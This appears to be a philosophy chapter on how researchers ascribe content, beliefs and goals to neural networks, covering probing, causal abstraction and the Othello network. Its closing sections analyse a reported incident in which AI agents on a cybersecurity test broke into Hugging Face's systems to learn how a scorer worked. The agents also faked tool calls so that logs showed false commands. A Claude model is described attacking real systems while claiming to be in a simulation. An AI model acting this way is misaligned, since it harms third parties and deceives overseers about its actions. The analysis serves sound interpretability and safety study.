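Several of the arguments about chatbots' words depended on whether anything inside a model is about bats or Robespierre. We could only guess at what goes on inside a person, but researchers can record every activation in a network, change any of them, and run the same input again. This gives them far better evidence than Lettvin and colleagues had about the frog, though rival content ascriptions may still all fit it.

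### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions on representation that many philosophers already accept and turns them into tests. The setting is a system that performs a task, where a task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. We cut the network at some layer. The layers before the cut turn each input into a list of activations, and the layers after it turn that list into an output. The lists for all the inputs in the task form a pattern of activations, which is the vehicle. Harding suggests that the pattern represents a property if it meets three criteria:

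- **Information:** the pattern bears information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

In one of Harding's invented examples, the language model BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, but it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb.

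To find out whether a network's activations carry information about a word's part of speech, we train a probe to predict the part of speech from the activations, then test it on sentences it wasn't trained on. If its average error on those sentences is low enough, the activations carry the information.

To test whether a network uses information about a word's part of speech, we change the activations so that probes become less certain about the part of speech, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. Harding calls the first requirement the ablate condition and the second the control condition. The network was using the information if its output then gets worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it used the information that "man" is singular, removing this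 information should bring both closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would also make the output worse, but it wouldn't show that the model had been using the noun's number.

To test for misrepresentation, we start with a sentence that BERT misjudged, the one about waltzes. We shift BERT's activations for it towards those that the probes classify as "noun", again without changing other properties. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

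Nobody knows directly how the later layers read the activations, so probes have to stand in for those layers. Harding therefore requires an intervention to work for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in, and provisionally proposes two restrictions on which probes are plausible. They should be linear, meaning they only take weighted sums of the activations before turning the result into probabilities, and they should be no larger than necessary.

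### What the tests take for granted

Harding doesn't offer the criteria as a definition of representation, and hopes that followers of both Millikan and Neander can adapt them. The criteria still aren't neutral, because they count an activation as misrepresenting something when correcting it improves the output, and the researcher stipulates which outputs are good. Harding stipulates the task to avoid having to solve the grounding problem first, but a theorist who thinks that an animal's or a network's own history sets the standard of success would want to check that the task is the right one. As Harding notes, followers of Neander would usually deny that a state misrepresents anything when the mechanism works properly and only the surroundings are unhelpful, but the test for misrepresentation doesn't make that exception.

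The researcher also has to name the property beforehand. We can train a probe for parts of speech because linguists have labelled them, but a network might rely on a property that nobody has thought of.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about language models, are stricter than Harding about what each kind of experiment supports. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, we may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer represents refusal. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, we may say that the change has this effect on the prompts we tried, but not that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Experiments narrow the hypotheses to a set that we can't tell apart with the tests done so far. The paper's example is a magnetised and an unmagnetised iron filing,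 which seem identical until someone holds a magnet near them.

### The Othello network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to find a represented world inside a network. It uses the game Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The disc on a square can therefore change colour many times after it is placed.

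Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Each game was written as a sequence of words from a vocabulary of 60, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The network received no rules or pictures of the board, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. Its top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. In games it had never encountered, this copy chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

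They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives each kind of probe's lowest error rate across the eight layers. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

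The row for the untrained network matters because a powerful probe might work out the board from the moves by itself. The two-layer probe couldn't do that here, so its low error on the trained networks reflects something they had learned.

Li and colleagues intervened by choosing one square and adjusting the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board from information that the change hadn't reached. They then compared the moves the network ranked highest with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that can arise in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 that no legal game can reach.

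By Harding's standards this is good evidence of both information and use. Li and colleagues' method of changing the activations could also have disturbed information about other squares, a risk Harding warns about. But the set of legal moves depends on many squares, so serious damage to that information would probably have caused errors in the network's predictions. The evidence for misrepresentation is less direct. After an intervention, the activations fit a board that doesn't match the moves played, so error is clearly possible. A more direct test would start from one of the network's own illegal moves and check whether correcting a single square in the activations removes it.

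It is less clear that the activations are about a board. The network was trained only on lists of moves, and the list determines the position, so we could instead say that a state means "the moves so far leave E6 black". This reading is compatible with the unreachable positions, which no list of moves leads to, because each square's state could still be false by itself, just as somebody can believe several things that can't all be true. The board reading is shorter and explains why the network handles positions that could not have occurred in training. I doubt that anything else distinguishes the two readings, since a position in Othello is more or less whatever the moves have produced.

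### "Black" or "mine"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear, because only the two-layer probes worked well. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler linear probe works well on the same network if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

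A little arithmetic explains how this could make such a difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is "mine", meaning that it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it is "theirs". Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then

*c* = *m* × *t*,

where 1 is black and −1 is white. Suppose that *m* and *t* are all a linear probe has to go on. It computes *am* + *bt* + *k* for some constants and answers "black" if the result is positive. A black disc can be mine on Black's turn or theirs on White's turn, so both *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* must be positive. Adding them gives 2*k* > 0. The two cases of a white disc require *a* − *b* + *k* and −*a* + *b* + *k* to be negative, which gives 2*k* < 0. No choice of constants does both, but a probe with two layers can manage it.

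Whether "mine" is the more correct ascription or only the more convenient one depends on what we are ascribing it to. One candidate is the weighted sum of activations that is high for "mine". On White's turn, this sum is high for white discs. If it meant *black*, it would be wrong about every disc on the board whenever White was about to move. An ascription that implies an error should help us explain a failure, but the network makes almost no illegal moves on White's turns, so there is almost nothing for these errors to explain. *Mine* is therefore the more correct reading of this sum. An intervention could confirm this. If we raise the sum for some square on White's turn, the moves the network predicts as legal should change as though the disc there were white.

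If we ascribe content to the pattern of activations as a whole, the case is closer. Anyone who has *m* and *t* can work out the colour, so the pattern carries information about both ownership and colour. But the rules of Othello depend only on which discs are the current player's and which are the opponent's, so a network that has *m* gains nothing for this task by working out the colour. That favours *mine* on Harding's use criterion, though not conclusively, since the network might still work out the colour and use it. For a spectator following the game, "black" is still the more convenient word.

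Both are early results about a single small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report accuracies of up to 99% in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and say that the models learned very similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models induce the layout of the board. Their results make it unlikely that the first network was a fluke. But similarity between the models doesn't settle their content, for the same reason it didn't in the case of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

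### Causal abstraction

Probes test one property at a time, but people often want to say that a network follows a whole procedure. Causal abstraction makes such claims precise by matching the network to a simpler causal model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The answer is "yes" when one pair is two diamonds and the other is two smiling faces, and also when one pair is a diamond and a circle and the other is a smiling face and a frowning one.

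An obvious procedure has three steps. *B*₁ records whether the first two objects match, *B*₂ records whether the second two match, and the output is "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ have the same value. This is a causal model because it also specifies what would happen if we intervened on a step. For example, if both pairs match but we force *B*₂ to "different", the output becomes "no".

The network implements the procedure if we can match its activations to these variables so that interventions have corresponding effects. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

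*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

*L* is the network and *H* is the simpler model. On the left side, we perform an intervention *i* on the network, run it, and translate the result into the simpler model's terms with *τ*. On the right side, we translate the intervention with *ω* and then run the simpler model. The two sides have to agree for every intervention we have matched.

The variables seldom correspond to single units. A network might store *B*₂ in the sum of two activations, so we could learn little about it from either one alone. Geiger and colleagues therefore let us redescribe the activations in new coordinates before matching them to the variables, as we might rotate a map to line it up with the streets. In earlier work, Geiger found that rotating the coordinates was enough to reveal the three-step procedure in a network trained on the matching task.

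On their account, if we take for granted what the inputs and outputs represent, the part of the network that corresponds to *B*₂ represents that the two faces have the same expression, because it plays *B*₂'s role in the procedure. It carries the information, the network uses that information, and setting this part to the wrong value produces the wrong answer.

Geiger and colleagues' treatment of error is more difficult. Suppose the network treats one particular pair of different faces as a match. We would like to say it misrepresents them, but we could also describe a second procedure that differs only in counting this pair as a match, and the network implements that procedure perfectly. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to procedures instead of causes. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate model to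 a more accurate one, perhaps because the less accurate one is simpler.

The same difficulty arises in practice. Researchers usually intervene by copying activations from one input into the network's processing of another, for example from a matching pair into a non-matching one. Harding points out that this sets the variable to "match" only if the network represented the copied pair correctly, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

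### The non-linear representation dilemma

Rotation is a modest sort of redescription. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any redescription at all, as long as it is reversible. They proved that every network then implements every algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with strings of text.
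- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so nothing about the input gets lost.
- At every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables to fit.
- The network solves the task.

None of these is very hard to meet in practice. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for the usual kind of language model before training, if we ignore rounding.

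Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations contain all the information about the input and, for any answer, some activations make the network give it. A complicated enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would answer after an intervention and choose activations that make the network give that answer, in which case the map does most of the computation.

The wolf network shows how bad this is, if we suppose that it is large enough to meet the assumptions. One procedure for classifying a photograph first checks whether it has an even number of dark pixels. It then checks whether the result ("yes" for even) matches the network's answer ("yes" for wolf), and outputs "wolf" if the two checks give the same result. This procedure always gives the same answer as the network. By the theorem, the network implements it, so some part of the network would represent whether the number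 of dark pixels is even.

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some. They tested each map on examples they hadn't used to train it, and scored it by how often the network's output after an intervention was the one the algorithm required. On the matching task, their most complex map scored over 80% with a small untrained network.

They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They tried to match Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to an algorithm whose one inner variable records the order in which the names appear. With a complex map, the score was 100% for untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to complete such sentences correctly only after about 3,000 training steps,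 but the most complex map scored nearly perfectly at every stage. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. But on the matching task, they failed for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object. Its score stayed at about 50% with every map used. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for this algorithm. Geiger and colleagues stress how hard the maps were to learn, but that difficulty applies much more to this algorithm than to the others.

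Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss information that a network stores in other ways, but if we allow every map, we learn nothing about the network from the method. They see no principled way to choose a point in between.

### Which restrictions describe the network?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and call it a triviality argument. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, computations are everywhere. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map fits, since each map would in principle let us control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they think not every such claim explains much. These claims can be explanatory only if we restrict the maps, and each restriction could reflect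 a fact about the network or only our preference.

A network stores a variable linearly if a weighted sum of its activations carries that variable. Whether it does is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but the rule that only linearly stored variables count as represented needs a reason. One decent reason is that each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick up a linearly stored variable in a single step. But later layers can also combine several sums to recover variables that no single sum carries. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Csordás and others in which small networks stored sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, though they know of no such example in a large pretrained language model. Linearity therefore looks like a good rule of thumb about networks, with possible exceptions, rather than part of what representation is.

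Simplicity seems more of a preference, because what is simple depends on where we start. "Mine" is a complicated combination of colour and whose turn it is if we start with those two, but colour is the complicated one if we start with "mine" and whose turn it is. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with the same structure. It computes whether the first pair of objects matches and computes the final answer directly from all four objects, with no component for the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when the first result agrees with the final answer, so we can use a suitable map to find that variable in the circuit. Most people would be reluctant to say that the circuit represents whether the second pair matches.

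For Othello, the activations break the symmetry by giving us a starting point from which "mine" takes one weighted sum and colour takes more. Once we agree how to measure complexity, how complex a map must be to reach a given score is therefore a fact about the network. In Sutter and colleagues' own results, untrained models need the most complex maps, and simpler maps come to work as the model learns the task. We can report how the score varies with complexity without choosing a cut-off, but we need one to give a yes-or-no answer.

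Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation. If we explain a child's success on the matching task with shapes and faces by the three-step procedure, we should expect her to succeed when we replace the faces with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, she didn't have a general representation of sameness. They cite Huang and others, who used variables found with linear maps to help predict how a language model would behave on changed versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. Whether an ascription predicts new cases in this way is a matter of fact.

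But we decide which new cases to try. Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on new examples of the same kind, and untrained networks passed, so the new cases have to differ more from the original ones. We also can't require success in every case, because then nothing could ever misrepresent. As with the beach photographs, we have to decide whether a failure refutes the ascription or is a misrepresentation by the unit.

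Experiments can still tell procedures apart. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the procedures sorted the numbers and two counted them. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Sun and Toneva then measured how well a linear map could turn one network's activations into another's. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures, but 0.01 between sorting and counting. So networks that behave almost identically can differ measurably inside. The method shows whether two networks share a procedure, but not what the procedure is, and Sun and Toneva say that matching a network to an algorithm doesn't guarantee that the network implements it.

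### Adding and removing snow

The *snow* and *wolf* readings of the wolf network don't depend on complicated maps. Both concern the same single unit, so they are equally linear and simple. The obvious experiment is to edit the photographs or the unit and measure the change in the "wolf" score. The table shows how to describe the results under each reading.

| Experiment and result | If the unit means *snow* | If it means *wolf* |
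|---|---|---|
| We switch the unit off for a wolf on snow, and the "wolf" score falls | The network has lost accurate evidence | The network has lost a correct identification |
| We paint snow under a dog on grass, and the unit and the "wolf" score both go up | The unit is right about the snow, and the next step goes wrong | The painted snow has fooled the unit |
| We erase the snow around a wolf, and the unit goes off | The unit responds correctly to the change | The unit no longer recognises the wolf |

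These experiments prove that the network uses the unit and that snow activates it whether or not there is a wolf, but not that the unit means *snow*. Steam from a shower can set off a fire alarm, and a technician could show that the sensor responds to particles in the air and not to flames. We would still call it a false alarm because the alarm's purpose is to detect fires, and testing the sensor won't reveal that purpose.

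Harding's control condition would separate the two readings if we could make a snow probe less certain without changing a wolf probe's answer. We can't, because both probes read the same single unit. When the unit is active, the snow probe predicts "snow" with 100% confidence and the wolf probe predicts "wolf" with 90%. If we set the unit by a coin flip, both fall to 50%. Harding allows that when we can't control for one property while changing another, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

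Harding also mentions testing on inputs where the two properties don't always occur together. We could use photographs in which half of the wolves and half of the dogs stand on snow. The unit carries no information about wolves in such a set, so *wolf* fails the information criterion there. A defender of *wolf* will answer that the network's task was to sort photographs like the ones in training, where the unit did carry such information. In Harding's framework, the researcher chooses which set of inputs to test on.

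In the Othello case, if the "mine" sum meant *black*, it would be wrong on half of the turns, but those errors would not match any wrong answers from the network. Here, if the unit means *wolf*, its errors do explain the network's wrong answers about dogs on snow. *Snow* explains them equally well, and no further change to the photographs or the unit favors either explanation.

### How the three positions read the results

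For a realist, the experiments measure facts on which content depends, but the relevant facts differ from theory to theory. On Fodor's theory, painting snow into the photographs and erasing it tests asymmetric dependence directly, and the results count against *wolf* as the content. On Millikan's theory, the reason training kept the connection to the "wolf" score matters more. We could study that reason by retraining the network on photographs in which snow and wolves were unrelated.

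Historical theories like hers also answer part of the dilemma. Nothing has selected the activations of an untrained network, so they have no functions and represent nothing, however well a map fits them. This restriction doesn't depend on which maps anyone prefers. It helps less with trained networks, where many algorithms may fit the same activations and the training history has to favour one of them.

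Interpretationists can use Dennett's test for real patterns if they count the length of the map as part of the description. By this test, the network doesn't implement the algorithm if the map, the algorithm and the exceptions together are no shorter than a full list of what the network does. This gives people who accept Dennett's view a principled cut-off. It probably excludes the procedure with the dark pixels.

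Comparing description lengths doesn't settle whether the unit's content is *snow* or *wolf*. On the *wolf* reading, the 50 dogs among the 500 training photographs that activate the unit must be listed as the unit's errors. With the code from Dennett's example, that takes about 500 × *H*(0.1) ≈ 234 bits. On the *snow* reading, the unit makes no errors, but the rule that snow indicates a wolf has the same 50 exceptions, which also take 234 bits to list. Dennett accepted ties of this kind, and Lewis hoped to rule them out. Joshi and colleagues, who cite Quine and Davidson on interpreting a stranger's language, would say that the experiments identify a class of interpretations but don't single out one of them.

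Deflationists will agree with much of this. Egan's conditions for ascribing content, correlation and use, are close to Harding's first two criteria. The task that Harding lets the researcher stipulate is also close to the ability that Egan's theorist wants to explain. Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about representation are closely connected to our explanatory aims, though they don't call themselves deflationists.

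The Othello result shows a limit on how far those aims reach. Even a commentator who finds it easier to talk about black and white can't say that the "mine" sum represents black discs, because it doesn't track them on White's turn. Egan can accept this, since for her the correlation belongs to the theory proper and not to the gloss. But then experiments settle much that we might have left to convenience. In the wolf network, the only question left for the gloss is whether the unit or the final layer is at fault when the network classifies a husky on a sled run as a wolf.

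## Ascribing beliefs and goals to language models

The dispute about the wolf network's unit is over which feature of a photograph the unit represents. When we say that a language model believes Paris is in France, or wants to pass a test, we ascribe a whole proposition and an attitude to it, and we could be wrong about either.

If researchers find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active inside a model, they still don't know which proposition the model is representing. As Chalmers points out, it could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if they knew the proposition, they wouldn't know the model's attitude towards it, as the example of the war showed. The model might believe it, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it to see what follows. For example, a person can suppose that it is raining and conclude that the match would be off, without believing that it is raining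 or wanting it to rain.

The difference between supposing and believing matters especially for language models, because users often ask them to write fiction or consider hypothetical cases. If a user asks a model to plan a picnic on the assumption that it will rain, the model may suggest a tent and spare socks, just as it would if it believed it would rain. The difference appears only when the user asks about something outside the picnic plan, such as whether the garden needs watering. A model that was only supposing it would rain shouldn't rely on that assumption in its answer.

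### Thought logging

Chalmers calls explaining an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes "propositional interpretability." His long-term aim for it is thought logging, which would automate computational interpretation by keeping a running list of a system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes. Here is a short log adapted from his example of a chess program.

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
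| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 wins |
| Goal | The queen goes to f8 |
| Action | Queen to f8 |

Credence is degree of belief, so the program is 80% confident that the move wins. The left column matters as much as the right one, because if the first row were a judgement instead of a goal, the program would believe it had already won.

A complete log of a system's attitudes is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that snow is white arguably also believes that snow is white or it is Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the moment, or letting people search for the ones they care about. He would also like a log to show which earlier attitudes led to each new one, and by what mechanism.

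To produce even these four rows, a thought logger needs a theory of content that determines which proposition a state represents. According to Chalmers, theories based on information do well with perception, while theories based on use do better with abstract concepts such as democracy but often leave several candidate contents. The logger also needs a rule for attitudes. Under one common rule, a system wants an outcome, roughly, if its actions would bring that outcome about were its beliefs true. This runs into the same difficulty as Karl's umbrella, since a program that gives away its queen may want to win and expect a checkmate, or want to lose and see that it will. To tell which, the logger would have to look at later moves, or at states inside the program that it could identify independently.

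No existing method does all of this. Several recover parts of a log, mostly the parts about belief.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model stores a fact. Chalmers describes the best-known example, from work by Meng and others in 2022. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the language model GPT-J outputs "Paris". When the researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", the model no longer outputs "Paris". They then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Restoring the last layer before the output has the largest effect, as expected. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer has the next largest effect, which suggests that this layer is important for representing that the tower is in Paris.

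Researchers then adjusted the middle layer until the model answered "Rome". Its answers to related questions changed too. For example, the edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This is better evidence of a changed belief than the answer "Rome" alone, because a belief should affect many different answers.

But the change didn't spread everywhere. When the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers also reports that the method treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, so it may find something tied to particular words rather than the concept. The method also works on only one fact at a time, and somebody has to choose that fact beforehand.

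Unedited models can have the same weakness, so it may not show that the edit changed a habit of speech rather than a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model handles "A is B" but fails with "B is A". If the model's original knowledge about Paris also worked in only one direction, the edit may have replaced one partial belief with another.

The separate treatment of "cheese" and "fromage" may also be out of date. Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2025 work that traced the steps inside a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that work, the same core features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate circuits for each language handled only the final translation. The methods differ, so this doesn't directly test the earlier result, but it makes it less likely that language models in general store only facts about words.

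### Probes that ignore "not"

Causal tracing examines how a model's internal state affects its output. Researchers who train truth probes instead look in the activations for a difference between sentences the model takes to be true and those it takes to be false. In one test of the probes from 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann added negation and found that probes that did well on ordinary statements failed to generalise to negated ones.

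An invented example shows why this is so damaging. Suppose a probe is right about 90% of sentences such as "Paris is in France", and that it gives the same verdict when we insert "not". It will then be right about only 10% of the negated sentences. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it gives "Paris is not in France" 0.9 as well, and the two add up to 1.8 instead of 1. Whatever this probe reads, it isn't whether the model takes the sentence to be true. It might be reading whether the sentence mentions things that often occur together. (The model itself may still have beliefs, which a better probe could find.)

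The four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed for a belief-like representation would rule this probe out. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to be accurate. Coherence requires it to respect logical relations, such as that between a sentence and its negation. Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects, such as cities and chemistry. The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output.

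Accuracy is a reasonable requirement even though beliefs can be false, because we can recognise a false belief only against a background of true ones, as Davidson argued about interpreting a speaker. If a state matched the locations of cities no more often than chance, we would have little reason to say that it was about their locations.

I think the conditions are better at separating belief from noise than from supposition. A model writing a novel in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome should keep track of that location coherently and use it in every chapter. The accuracy condition would count against calling this state a belief, but only because the tower is really in Paris. If the novel got the location right, we would need to know whether the state still affected the model's answers after the story ended.

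Newer methods overcome some of the other limits of truth probes. Even if we know that the concepts *Greg*, *Maria*, *Italy* and *France* are all active, we don't know who lives where. Chalmers describes a method from 2024 that finds the names and the countries with separate probes, then uses a third to determine which name goes with which country. This yields propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only of kinds the researchers have prepared for. Activation oracles, a method from 2026 that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, are more flexible. These are language models trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. They have detected problems that fine-tuning introduced, even in cases quite unlike their training examples.

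That is closer to a thought log, but someone still has to check the oracle's answers. Chalmers raises this difficulty for probes in general. If we wrote the story, we know whether a key is in a chest, but for most subjects we have no known answers to check against. Even when we do, they tell us what is true, not what the model believes.

Behavioural tests avoid some of this difficulty because they compare a model's answers with one another. Smolin and Wilder's experiments with a single degree of belief suggest that the most capable models have and use something coherent, but the experiments provide little evidence about lasting goals.

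### Representation without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein look for both representations and dispositions to act. For representations, they take conditions from five kinds of theory instead of choosing one theory, and argue that language models meet all the conditions.

Two of the conditions are that internal states carry information about the world and that these states affect what the system does. The network that learned Othello is their main example of both. They also cite work showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for possible rhymes before it writes the line that leads up to them.

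Another condition is that the states take part in something like ordinary reasoning. In one study, GPT-4 read short stories about an object and judged whether it was, for example, a mop. People's judgements depend partly on whether somebody made the object for wiping up water, but more on whether it has a handle and something absorbent at the end. GPT-4's judgements followed the same pattern.

Some theories require a representation to share the structure of what it represents, and Goldstein and Levinstein use colours as evidence that language models can meet this condition. Researchers showed GPT-3, which had learned only from text, the numerical codes for some shades of red. It could then work out which codes went with blue, so it seems to have had a map of how colours relate to each other and needed only a few examples to match it to the codes. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training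 meets the fifth condition, selection, by keeping weights that reduce the loss.

The evidence is mixed. They mention models that navigated well in tests even though their internal city maps were incoherent, and a suggestion that the Othello network chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. They attribute failures like these to complex, context-sensitive representations.

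This is a strong case against the view that language models represent nothing. It gives less guidance about what they represent, because the theories disagree about that. Dretske, Fodor, Neander and Millikan can all agree that the wolf network's unit has a content and still give four different answers about what it is, and a thought log needs one of those answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence about action doesn't settle the question. Language models behave as if they had goals. In bargaining games, an earlier model made more generous offers after receiving offers itself. Coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files, split a large task into smaller ones, test their work and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a bug in one file and wants to fix it.

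But Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The agent gets its goal from the user's prompt and usually starts each session with no memory of the last. Raphaël Millière argued in 2025 that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than real deliberation. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. If a small change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to say that the model was pursuing one goal.

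They offer two replies. We could treat each session as a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes.

The first reply seems better. People also take on goals because somebody asked them to, and a goal that lasts one afternoon can still explain what someone did that afternoon. The second reply risks explaining too much, because almost anything a model says could please somebody. We would need independent evidence of what the model believes to call its changing answers lies. Goldstein and Levinstein would like to see tests of how a model's strategy in a game holds up when the prompt changes.

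### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI at first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions, according to *AI Safety* (2026). In August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the research group Redwood Research.

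On both accounts, the agents wanted to pass. The accounts differ about what the agents thought they still needed. To pass a task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and submit a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Three facts support the scorer as the motive:

- The agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task without solving it.
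- Many were confident that nobody could solve their task in the intended way, which left no legitimate solution to steal.
- They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them if they had obtained the flag in some other way.

The belief about the scorer was false. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting their flags. This belief helps explain the attack in the same way that the belief of Shea's man helps explain why he misses his train. Without the agents' false belief, the attack makes little sense for an agent that already has its answer.

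Some of the evidence fits either motive. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), 93% of the agents' discussion concerned 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. That fits an interest in the scorer, but unsolved tasks are also a good reason to look for stolen solutions. The agents began looking for a way into Hugging Face when one of them noticed a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at a similar test. Those records could have contained both answers and clues about scoring. According to the same paper's summary, Hugging Face's investigators thought the agent had inferred that solutions were stored there.

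### How far to trust the agents' reasoning

Wijk and colleagues relied largely on messages between agents and on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. Chalmers thinks that such reasoning could, in the best case, serve as a thought log, because it is already in English and often states goals. But he warns that it often gives an inaccurate account of why a model gave an answer and is likely to leave out important attitudes.

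*Deviant Machines* treats the transcripts as accounts that agents give of their actions, not as reports of motive. It expresses high confidence that the agents carried out the attack but only medium confidence in any explanation of why. It also describes a case at Anthropic in which a Claude model attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first report, in July, relied partly on such statements, but its September assessment found that the model's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation. In follow-up experiments, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

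Some evidence about the Hugging Face agents doesn't depend on trusting what they said. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully faked tool calls, so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. These were small tests, but faking a call is pointless unless somebody or something will read the record. The faked calls support the belief about the scorer more directly than the motive for attacking Hugging Face, since an agent that feared the scorer could also have wanted answers.

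An experiment would be more convincing. We could truthfully tell some agents that only the flag counts. If they had wanted to learn about the scorer, those who already had their flags should submit them and lose interest in Hugging Face. If they wanted solutions for some other reason, the information should make less difference. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this on the main model involved because they had no access to it. Anthropic did something similar for another of its incidents. One Claude model had apparently taken being able to reach a system as permission to attack it, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised.

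Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis because there was so much text, and one version of that model had taken part in the attack. They report that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' stated reasons seem more convincing than they were.

Wanting to understand the scorer seems the better-supported motive, at least for agents that had their flags, but it probably wasn't the only one. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help each other. One leading agent also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. So "the agents wanted to understand the scorer" is at best true of most of them.

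### What would make the motive correct

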